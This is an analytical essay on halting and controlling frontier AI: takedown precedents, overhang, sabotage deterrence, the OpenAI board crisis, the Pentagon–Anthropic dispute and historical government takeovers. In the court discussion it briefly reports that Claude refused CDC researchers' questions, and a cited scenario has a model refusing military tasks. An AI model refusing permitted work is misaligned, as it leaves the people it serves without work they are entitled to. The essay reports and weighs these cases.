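| Botnet takedowns (*Marked for Disruption*) | Spam fell markedly after one large takedown in 2008 | For most takedowns, one model found little effect after six weeks |

If attacks fell by 30% and then recovered steadily over six weeks, the most effective of these booter seizures directly prevented only roughly six days' worth of attacks at the normal rate. The websites that returned still lost 80–90% of their visitors, presumably because many customers had found another service.

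The market closures mainly deterred casual users. Half of the closures were frauds by the operators and only nine were police raids, but users moved in much the same way after both. Those who moved to another market had typically traded about $3,900 in total, compared with about $390 for those who did not. On average, 66% of the users who moved chose the same new market. If AI users behave similarly, shutting down a model will deter committed attackers far less than it deters people who were just curious about misusing it.

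Some services also prepare for a takedown. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) examined the seizure of 15 booter addresses in December 2018 and found one of the services among the million most popular websites again three days later. It was using an address that had been registered that June and left unused.

Reducing demand sometimes worked better than removing supply. For six months from December 2017, British police paid for search advertisements warning people that such attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues write that attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks elsewhere continued to rise, and that the campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

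These cases probably understate how long it would take to replace a frontier AI model that has no equivalent, because training a leading model is far slower and more expensive than putting up a new website, which a criminal can do in a day. Once the weights of a comparable model are public, however, the cases overstate how much a shutdown reduces the danger. Users of a seized drug market have to find another market, but anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without relying on a service.

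### Do rivals gain ground?

A shutdown can also help developers who have no access to the stopped model, because they keep working. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. If every American developer stopped training and Chinese developers continued at the same pace, the average lead would disappear after seven months. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September equaled about 5% of that lead, and other American companies kept working.

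A rival may take even longer to catch up than the seven-month figure suggests. Developers who are behind can learn from the leader's methods and products, so they would progress more slowly if the leader stopped producing them. If a model is withdrawn from customers while its developer continues training, as in the Fable 5 case, the lead need not shrink at all.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha points out that Anthropic's proposed safety rules allow a developer to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passes a dangerous level of capability without those safeguards. A company might want this option because its own caution would prevent less harm once a careless rival had a similar model. But if a shutdown let such a rival get ahead, it could also weaken safety at the company that stopped.

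### Does a halt store up a faster jump?

Opponents of long pauses in AI development often argue that they create an "overhang". During the pause, companies keep buying chips and researchers keep finding better ways to train models. When the pause ends, developers can use all of these gains at once, and abilities that would have arrived gradually appear suddenly. This argument applies to halts in training, so withdrawing one finished model creates no overhang if its developer keeps training new ones.

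The size of the jump depends on how fast chips and ideas accumulate. Let k be the factor by which available computing power grows in a year, i the factor by which better methods multiply its usefulness, and T the length of the halt in years. If a halt slows neither, the first large training run afterwards can be more powerful than the last one before it by a factor of

(k × i)^T.

If both factors are 2 (an invented figure), a one-year halt allows a fourfold jump when it ends. A two-week pause, like OpenAI's in August, allows a jump of only about 5%, so the argument is weak against pauses that short.

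Even the fourfold jump only takes developers to where they would have been without the halt, so the objection holds only if a sudden jump is more dangerous than a year of gradual progress. That is plausible, because smaller steps let people discover problems while they are still manageable. But defenders and safety researchers could use the year to prepare. Continuous development also does not guarantee small steps, since the large jump in cyber ability that AISI observed in April came without any halt.

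Chips would probably continue to accumulate during a halt, but more slowly. Companies would still need them to serve customers and could later use them for training. But if investors expected the halt to last, they would have less reason to pay for data centres intended for larger models. Ideas would probably accumulate more slowly too. Researchers can test some of them in small experiments, which OpenAI's August pause allowed to continue, but can judge the value of others only in large training runs. In the invented example, if computing power and methods each advanced at half their usual speed, the jump after a year would be twofold rather than fourfold, and development would be half a year behind where it would have been without the halt.

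Developers also need time to turn saved chips and ideas into a new model, and a government could limit how much computing power the first training runs after a halt may use. An overhang is most dangerous if every restriction ends on the same day and competing developers all rush to use what they have saved.

Supporters of a halt reply that it could cover computing power and research as well as training. Limits on chip production would reduce the overhang directly, and governments could monitor them fairly easily because few factories make the most advanced chips. Research is much harder to control. Governments might be able to enforce a ban on large experiments, but they could not stop people from thinking about better algorithms, and trying to do so would require very intrusive surveillance. A broad halt also deprives people of useful technology and gives each participating country a reason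 to suspect the others of cheating. It would address much of the overhang argument, but it would be far harder to agree on and maintain than a halt on training alone.

### Would sabotage make a rival state stop?

A state that cannot persuade its rival to halt might try to force it to stop. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could deter states from racing to build superintelligence, AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. In the standoff they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to gain dominance through AI, starting with covert interference and escalating to attacks on data centres if necessary.

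Ideally, the threat of sabotage would make carrying it out unnecessary, because nobody gains from a project that rivals will wreck. Once an attack happens, deterrence has failed, and the result depends on how the target responds.

The target state might stop if it expected every new attempt to fail and trusted its rival to stop too. Sabotage alone gives it no reason to trust its rival, so the two states would still need an agreement and a way to verify it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also propose tracking advanced chips and protecting model weights, but mainly to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Those controls would not prevent a major power from rebuilding with chips it already had.

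Rebuilding in secret seems at least as likely, because sabotage destroys equipment more easily than knowledge. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2010, and Iran replaced them. Neither country had a nuclear weapon ten years later, so the attacks may have delayed both programmes, but they did not make either government give up. A large AI project would be hard to hide completely because it needs many chips and enormous amounts of electricity. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold nevertheless argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states cannot monitor each other's progress reliably enough for the threat of sabotage to work. For example, a breakthrough in methods might be invisible from outside.

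Retaliation is the greatest danger. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised the comparison between threats to sabotage a rival's AI and nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens a state that attacks first, whereas a state that carried out a threat of sabotage would itself be attacking first, because it feared what its rival's research might lead to. The target would probably regard this as unprovoked and might strike back at the other side's data centres, which may also serve hospitals and banks. Large training runs sometimes fail by accident, so a state that expected sabotage could retaliate for an attack that never happened.

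Defenders of the strategy can answer that states that believe a rival is about to gain permanent dominance will consider sabotage anyway, and that clear limits are safer than improvisation. That is a reasonable argument for discussing red lines in advance, but it does not make the attacks more effective. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States more resilient, whoever leads in AI, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. This avoids provoking a rival, but it leaves the rival's system running and depends on defences that may not be ready in time.

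A foreign saboteur would also struggle to neutralize the threat. It may be able to destroy a data centre, but it cannot examine the model, fix what made it dangerous or confirm that no copy remains. The attack also gives the target a strong reason to hide its next project, which would make any later danger harder for outsiders to detect.

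## What happens when someone takes control of an AI developer?

Unlike a saboteur, someone who takes control of an AI developer could inspect the model, repair it, keep it in service or delete it. Which of these they can do depends on what they actually control and whether the people who know how to use it stay.

### What a developer needs to keep working

An AI developer's most obvious assets are its model weights and the computers that run them. It also needs the code that trains its models and serves them to customers, and security systems that protect the models and code from thieves. Contracts matter because developers rent much of their computing power and pay for it with money from customers and investors. A developer also needs staff who know how these parts work together, because a new controller with every file and password might still not know why a training run has failed.

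A government with the right legal authority can seize most of a developer's property by order. Weights and code are files, and the computers are in buildings that officials can find. Owners cannot easily move these assets abroad. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* points out that the main suppliers of data centres, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, have almost all of their AI data centres in the United States. The president could use export controls to stop a developer from shipping its chips abroad, and emergency economic powers to block the payments that a move would require.

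Staff can resign and join a competitor, because California does not enforce most agreements that would stop them. Drawing on a few years of technical work at a frontier developer, jhallard argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a handful of researchers can separate a leading developer from an average one. Much of what they know is unwritten, such as which surprising results to trust. Many of them are also rich enough to quit on principle. They are hard to replace with money alone. Meta hired leading researchers for enormous sums but, in jhallard's judgment, had still not caught up with the top American developers by early 2026.

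Suppose a developer depends on 20 people, and each has a 90% chance of staying after a takeover (these figures are invented). If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 stay is 0.9^20, or about 12%. A developer can usually survive a few departures, so 12% may understate its chance of continuing. But colleagues rarely decide independently, and a group that threatens to leave together has far more power than the same people resigning one by one.

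Someone who takes over a developer only to run a finished model needs fewer of these people than someone who wants to build the next model. But the finished model would soon lose its advantage, since Epoch AI estimates that Chinese developers are only about seven months behind.

### OpenAI's board crisis

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors took control of the company from its chief executive but lost it within days. A nonprofit board controlled the business that built and sold OpenAI's models, and a majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive. The directors' formal duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making AI benefit humanity, which took priority over investors' profits. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but could not appoint or remove directors.

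On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he then resigned as president. The board gave no examples to support its accusation. One of the four, Helen Toner, later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

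The directors had the legal power to do this, and OpenAI still had its weights, code and contracts. The board appointed two interim chief executives in three days. But on Monday Microsoft announced it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group and offered to take their colleagues too. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed.

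Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined it. Altman did not immediately get his board seat back, and he accepted an outside investigation.

Nobody knows how many employees would actually have left. They also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Microsoft made their threat to leave credible by offering them jobs and computing power. A government takeover might leave staff without such an alternative, particularly if it covered every large developer or stopped cloud companies from supplying a new developer. The board also weakened its position by failing to explain itself, and a controller that gave a persuasive public reason for taking over might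 keep more of the staff.

The law firm WilmerHale finished the investigation in March 2024 and concluded that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He rejoined the board with three new directors. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer's seat after the crisis and gave it up in July 2024. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors. Directors can still dismiss a chief executive, though Altman's return may make them more reluctant to do so.

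### The Pentagon's demands on Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began over contract terms. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had passed an 18-month security review and won an agreement worth up to $200 million. The agreement allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

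In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

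Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk implies that it endangers national security, while invoking the Act implies that it is essential.

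Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. On March 3 he issued formal designations under two laws, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

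The government never used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so it gained no control over Claude or the company's management. It tried to punish Anthropic by excluding the company.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the wider ban on March 26. Lin (2026) said the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could switch to another supplier. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

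Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon's justification was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three measures had been taken. The government had also dropped its central technical claim, that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after delivery. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and argued instead that it could not trust the company.

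Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers manipulation by "any person". The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm.

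The court asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and that Anthropic had said a possible Pentagon operation would break its terms. A refusal during combat could get people killed. The evidence of refusals is weak, because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

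The two interpretations of the law are compatible, but the courts also disagreed about motive. The D.C. Circuit concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its public statements. His ultimatum supports that view, since he offered to drop the threat if Anthropic accepted the term. The wider ban supports Lin's view, since the Pentagon could have solved a contract problem by cancelling the contract, without forbidding a contractor to use Claude for work unrelated to defence.

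On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026). *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request. The government answered on November 18 that the case raised no legal question of broad significance, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

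Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The court had apparently not announced a decision by early December, which left the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in force and the wider ban blocked.

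### What the dispute cost each side

The Pentagon lost a model that Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities". As of September, it expected to finish moving all its classified AI work to other models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The move took about seven months from the first order, even though the department was determined to leave and other developers wanted its business. During that time, the military still used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran, according to a CNBC report described in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). There is no public information on how much the Pentagon spent on the move or whether the replacements work as well.

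Lin noted in August that government officials were still discussing how to work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model, although Trump had said in February that the government would never do business with the company again.

Anthropic lost its Pentagon contracts. It presented evidence that cancellations could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April the D.C. Circuit called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" when it refused to suspend the designation during the war. Anthropic now says it has lost billions in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has confirmed a figure.

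Despite the losses, Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19. The shares sold at $83 each and closed the first day at $97.17. The price fell the next morning as Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk, but shares often fall after a first-day jump. The dispute hurt Anthropic without crippling it, partly because Lin had blocked the measures that would have affected its civilian business most.

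The effects on other suppliers may last longer. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling could allow a law traditionally associated with hostile or compromised suppliers to be used against American companies that restrict how the government uses their products. A smaller developer that depended more on government work might have given in before the deadline.

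### From contract terms to nationalization

As of December 2026, no government was publicly known to have taken over ownership or management of a frontier AI developer. In June The Cairo Review judged that the United States was not close to formal nationalization, and afterwards neither the courts nor the Pentagon changed who owned or ran Anthropic. China has more ways to direct its companies. ByteDance, for example, owns TikTok and also develops AI models. In 2021 state-linked investors took a 1% stake and a board seat in one of its important subsidiaries, which gave them influence over the company but not ownership of it.

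The Cairo Review predicts that US government control of AI developers would grow in stages. The government would first demand information, then make some releases conditional on its approval, and then tie developers to military and intelligence work. It would consider outright nationalization only if those measures failed or a crisis occurred. The US government already has powers to take some of these steps.

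| Measure | Legal basis | What the government gains | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Purchasing law | Use of a model on agreed terms | The developer can refuse |
| Exclusion | Supply-chain laws | Leverage, and defence systems free of the product | The government loses the model too |
| Reporting duties | Defense Production Act | Information about safety tests and computing power | No say over release |
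| Access restrictions | Export controls | Control over foreign users | Purely domestic use falls outside them |
| Priority orders | Defense Production Act | Delivery ahead of other customers | May not cover products that do not yet exist |
| Blocked transactions | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Power to stop money and technology leaving | Requires a foreign interest and a threat from abroad |
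| Part ownership | Negotiated purchase | Shares, and perhaps votes | The sellers must agree |
| Nationalization | A new law from Congress | Ownership and management | Compensation, and probably long litigation |

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put defence orders first. President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report safety tests and large computing clusters, under an order that Trump later revoked. Hegseth's threat went further because he wanted to change the terms on which Anthropic sold its product.

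He might have had a plausible case as long as the restrictions existed only in a contract. Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would have been much harder. In jhallard's imagined escalation, the government wins access to a model, but the model refuses some military tasks. Officials then need a product that the developer has never made, and they cannot specify exactly how to make it. A developer could also argue that an order to change a model's outputs violates its freedom of speech, a question no court has settled.

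Outright seizure would be harder still. Redwood Research notes that the parts of the Defense Production Act that allowed the government to take property have expired, and that a president needs Congress's consent to seize a company. The Supreme Court applied that limit to President Truman's seizure of steel mills in 1952. The Constitution also requires fair compensation, which would be a huge sum for a company worth more than $1 trillion. Google's AI work would also be hard to separate from the company's search engine, cloud service and phones.

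Buying shares avoids some of these problems. The US government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and The Cairo Review reports that in June 2026 Trump showed interest in public stakes in leading AI developers. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization", though The Cairo Review interprets this as contingency planning.

### The case for state control

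One argument for government control is that a hostile state might steal the weights of a leading model, and intelligence agencies know more about such thieves than a company does. The Cairo Review argues that by giving Mythos only to selected partners, Anthropic has already accepted that some models are too consequential to sell like ordinary products.

Governments can require strong security from private AI companies without owning them, as they do with weapons manufacturers, and inspect the results. Governments have also failed to protect sensitive information in their own custody. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen the background-check records of about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. State ownership would add the most where a developer refuses to pay for protection even when fined.

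The other argument is about who should decide. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential military technology reserves control over its lawful uses. Voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's chief executive.

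Anthropic replies that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and that a company is not making them when it declines to sell something. This is convincing while the Pentagon has alternatives, and Hegseth told Amodei that it had many. It would be less convincing if one developer had a model that no other could match, because that developer could then determine what the military could do by refusing to sell. Even then, Congress could set the rules for surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would put the decision under public authority without giving one cabinet secretary control of a company.

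### The case against it

A takeover could destroy much of what the government wanted. In jhallard's scenario, staff under compulsion first work more slowly, and then a few senior researchers leave. Investors become nervous, the government has to rescue the company, and security clearances divide its staff. The state ends up controlling a developer that has fallen behind. This is a thought experiment, but the OpenAI crisis shows that staff can make legal control almost worthless within days. According to the Cairo Review, even Beijing has reason to avoid a forced takeover, because a nationalized developer could lose its best researchers.

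Supporters of state control can answer that public service attracts talented people too, especially in an emergency, and that a government could match private pay. If every developer came under the same rules, researchers would gain little by moving to a competitor. But they could still retire or change fields, and rivals' staff might be no more willing to work under state control. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March, although their own companies stood to gain from its exclusion.

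Abuse of power is a more serious objection. A government could turn mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two uses that Anthropic refused, against its opponents. A developer's refusal is a weak check, but nationalization would remove it. Supporters of nationalization can reply that private owners can also abuse a powerful model, and that courts and legislatures can restrain a government. The 2026 litigation only partly supports that reply. Lin stopped the broadest measures within a month, but the D.C. Circuit deferred to the Pentagon during a war, which is when a government is most likely to claim exceptional powers.

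State control might also slow safety work. In jhallard's scenario, senior alignment researchers, who try to make models follow human intentions, leave first because an order to remove a model's refusals affects their work most directly. Secrecy could also keep out independent reviewers such as METR. But a public owner would not have to worry about losing customers, so it could delay a dangerous model longer than a company could. Merging the leading developers would also end the race between them. Both benefits depend on the government caring more about safety than about staying ahead of foreign rivals. In February the Pentagon demanded fewer restrictions on Claude, though a civilian agency with a different mandate might ask for more.

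## How did earlier emergency takeovers of companies and public bodies end?

No government is known to have taken over a frontier AI developer, so evidence on how that might go has to come from other kinds of takeover. American governments have taken control of railroads, steel mills, mortgage companies, banks and schools, often in a hurry. Some of these takeovers ended within weeks, but the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have been under federal control since 2008.

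| | Railroads, 1917–1920 | Steel mills, 1952 | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, from 2008 | Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | School districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Wartime congestion | Threatened strike during a war | Near-collapse in the housing crash | Run by depositors | Weak finances or test scores |
| Legal basis | 1916 law | President's claimed constitutional powers | 2008 law | Bank-failure law | State law |
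| Who ran it next | Railroad executives under a federal director | The companies' own presidents | New chief executives, same staff | New chief executive, same staff | Usually a state appointee |
| Performance | Backlog cleared at a large loss | Mills mostly kept running | Mortgage lending continued | Depositors regained access in a weekend | No average gain in test scores |
| Compensation | Past average income | None settled | Owners kept shares of uncertain value | Shareholders unprotected | No owners to pay |
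| Return | President's decision, after 26 months | Court ruling, after eight weeks | None by November 2026 | Sale, after 17 days | Varies, sometimes over a decade |

### The railroads in the First World War

In 1917 the American railroads could not cope with wartime traffic. A voluntary board of railroad executives cut the number of cars stuck at East Coast ports to 60,000 by July, but by early November the number exceeded 180,000, according to Financial History (2024). On December 26 President Woodrow Wilson took possession of the railroads under a 1916 law that allowed this in wartime.

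Wilson put Treasury Secretary William McAdoo in charge. McAdoo divided the rail network into seven regions and chose experienced railroad executives to run them, but made them resign from their old companies. Executives who stayed with the companies looked after shareholders and creditors and had no say in running the trains. The new administration could then share cars and terminals among former competitors and send freight by the fastest route, whoever owned the track.

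McAdoo (1918) wrote in *Report to the President* that the eastern lines had about 180,000 more loaded cars than normal when he took over, and no excess by September. This drop may overstate what the takeover achieved, because an unusually severe winter had made the congestion worse. The voluntary board had also cut the backlog by the previous summer, but it returned in the autumn. McAdoo was judging his own work, too. He claimed to have eliminated 400 of 2,325 senior posts, but his table lists 136 officers in the new regional and central offices, so the net reduction was 264.

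U.S. Congress (1918) set the terms for the owners in the Federal Control Act, passed in March, almost three months after the takeover. The government could guarantee each company an annual payment of up to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. It would keep anything the railroad earned above that payment and make up any shortfall. It also had to return the property in substantially the same condition. A company that rejected the government's offer could take up to 90% of the estimated payment and argue for the rest before a panel of referees, and then in court.

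McAdoo raised wages and increased freight rates by an average of 25% to cover the cost, but expenses still exceeded receipts by about $1.12 billion over 26 months, according to an official estimate reported by Time. The government spent another $536 million guaranteeing the companies' earnings for six months after it returned the railroads. The companies also claimed $768 million in compensation for poor maintenance.

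The act limited federal control to 21 months after the president proclaimed the exchange of ratifications of the peace treaty. Because the Senate refused to approve the Treaty of Versailles, the 21 months had not even begun when the railroads went back to their owners on March 1, 1920. McAdoo had recommended another five years of federal control, but Wilson decided to end it, and Congress passed a law to manage the transition. By then, Financial History notes, the patriotic spirit that had made people tolerate the restrictions had faded.

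The accounts took longer to settle. The owners of two small railroads reached a final settlement in July 1921, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Pittsburgh Ry Co*. The National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records* states that the federal railroad agency lasted until 1939, mostly to deal with such claims.

### Truman and the steel mills

On April 8, 1952, hours before a national steel strike was due, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. Truman said a halt in steel production would endanger American troops fighting in Korea. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running their mills for the government, and the union called off the strike, so almost nothing changed in practice the next morning.

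Truman's legal position was much weaker than Wilson's. No law authorised the seizure, so he relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it. Truman reported the seizure to Congress and invited it to choose another course, but Congress did nothing.

A federal judge ruled against the seizure on April 29. The workers walked out, then returned after an appeals court suspended the ruling. On June 2 the Supreme Court also ruled against the seizure, by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither authorised the seizure order.

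Justice Robert Jackson agreed, and his separate opinion became more influential. He wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its will. He put the steel seizure in the weakest category because Congress had provided other ways of handling such disputes.

The companies got their mills back immediately, and a 53-day strike began the same day. The seizure had postponed the strike by about eight weeks but had not settled the dispute over wages and prices that caused it. The government lost control because it had no legal authority, even though it had kept the right people in charge and given them a clear task.

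### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, package them into securities for investors, and guarantee those investors against borrowers' defaults. Private shareholders owned both companies, but investors assumed the government would never let them fail. When house prices collapsed, the companies' losses threatened to stop much of the country's mortgage lending.

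This time Congress acted first, passing a law in July 2008 that created the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) and strengthened the government's power to place the companies in conservatorship. In a conservatorship, a regulator takes over the powers of directors, managers and shareholders to keep a company operating. The FHFA used this power on September 6. It replaced both chief executives but kept most of the staff, and the companies continued to buy mortgages. The Treasury promised to cover their losses in return for preferred shares and the right to buy 79.9% of their ordinary shares.

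The takeover achieved its immediate aim of keeping mortgage lending going. The government also profited, as the Treasury put in about $191 billion and had received about $300 billion by 2019. From 2012, the Treasury took nearly all the companies' profits. Existing shareholders kept their shares but lost almost all their claim to those profits, and in 2021 the Supreme Court rejected their main argument, that the FHFA had exceeded its powers.

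In 2008, the Federal Housing Finance Agency said it would end its conservatorship of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac once it judged them safe and solvent again, but it set no date. The companies returned to profit within a few years, but they still underpin roughly 70% of American home loans, according to KIOS's *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky* (2026). Experts warn that investors would demand higher returns without an explicit government guarantee, which would probably make mortgages more expensive (Delouya, *Trump administration's plan to spin off mortgage giants Fannie and Freddie*, 2026). The government could sell the companies a guarantee, but borrowers might end up paying for that too.

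President Trump failed to end the conservatorship of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in his first term and tried again in his second. Bloomberg's *Trump Says US Still Weighing Share Sale for Fannie, Freddie* (2026) reported that in 2025 the White House was considering selling 5% to 15% of the companies' shares to raise about $30 billion. In June 2026, Trump gave the FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, a second job as acting director of national intelligence, and said a sale was "not a rush". By November the effort had collapsed, as Pascus (2026) reported in *How the push to privatization fell apart at Fannie Mae and Freddie*.

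In 2025 Pulte, who had nothing to do with the 2008 crisis, used powers created for it to dismiss a large share of both boards, and he made himself chairman of each company. The economist Simon Johnson, whom Pulte had removed from one of the boards, considers the chairmanships legally dubious because federal law bars the FHFA's director from holding office at either company. The agency says Pulte has the authority.

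### How the government closes a bank

The United States has prepared most thoroughly for emergency takeovers of failed banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank for each type of account ownership. Banks pay for this through regular premiums, so the money is available before a failure. The usual procedure has five steps.

1. **Preparation.** When a bank is close to failing, the FDIC studies its records and quietly invites healthy banks to bid for it. The bids may cover all the deposits or only the insured ones, and some or all of the loans.
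2. **Closure.** The authority that licensed the bank closes it, usually on a Friday evening, and appoints the FDIC as receiver. The receiver takes over the bank's property and winds up its affairs.
3. **Transfer.** The FDIC normally has to choose the option that costs its insurance fund least. Usually another bank takes over the deposits. If there is no acceptable buyer, the FDIC can pay insured depositors directly or create a bridge bank, a temporary bank that it controls.
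4. **Access.** Staff reconcile the accounts over the weekend. Customers can normally keep using their cards and cheques, and on Monday the branches open under the buyer's name.
5. **Losses.** The receiver sells whatever the buyer did not take. Depositors have priority over ordinary creditors, and shareholders are last in line. The FDIC takes the place of the insured depositors it has paid and shares in the proceeds with the uninsured ones.

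Suppose a customer has D dollars in one account and the receiver eventually recovers a share r of the deposits the buyer did not take on. If D is more than $250,000 and the buyer takes only insured deposits, the customer receives

250,000 + r × (D − 250,000).

Suppose a customer has $1 million in the account and r is 0.8 (both figures are invented). The customer gets $850,000. The insured $250,000 is available almost immediately, but the remaining $600,000 may arrive in instalments over months or years. A company that needs the money for Friday's wages could fail while it waits.

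A bridge bank may operate for two years, and the FDIC can extend that by up to three more. In practice, the limit matters less than the FDIC's strong preference for selling quickly, because customers and employees leave a bank whose future is uncertain.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion for the day after. They had good reason to withdraw quickly because more than 90% of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit.

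California's regulator closed the bank on the morning of Friday, March 10, without waiting for the end of the business day. The run left no time for the usual quiet auction. The FDIC transferred the insured deposits to a new temporary institution and promised access to them by Monday. Uninsured depositors would receive part of their money within a week, and a certificate for a share of whatever the FDIC recovered later.

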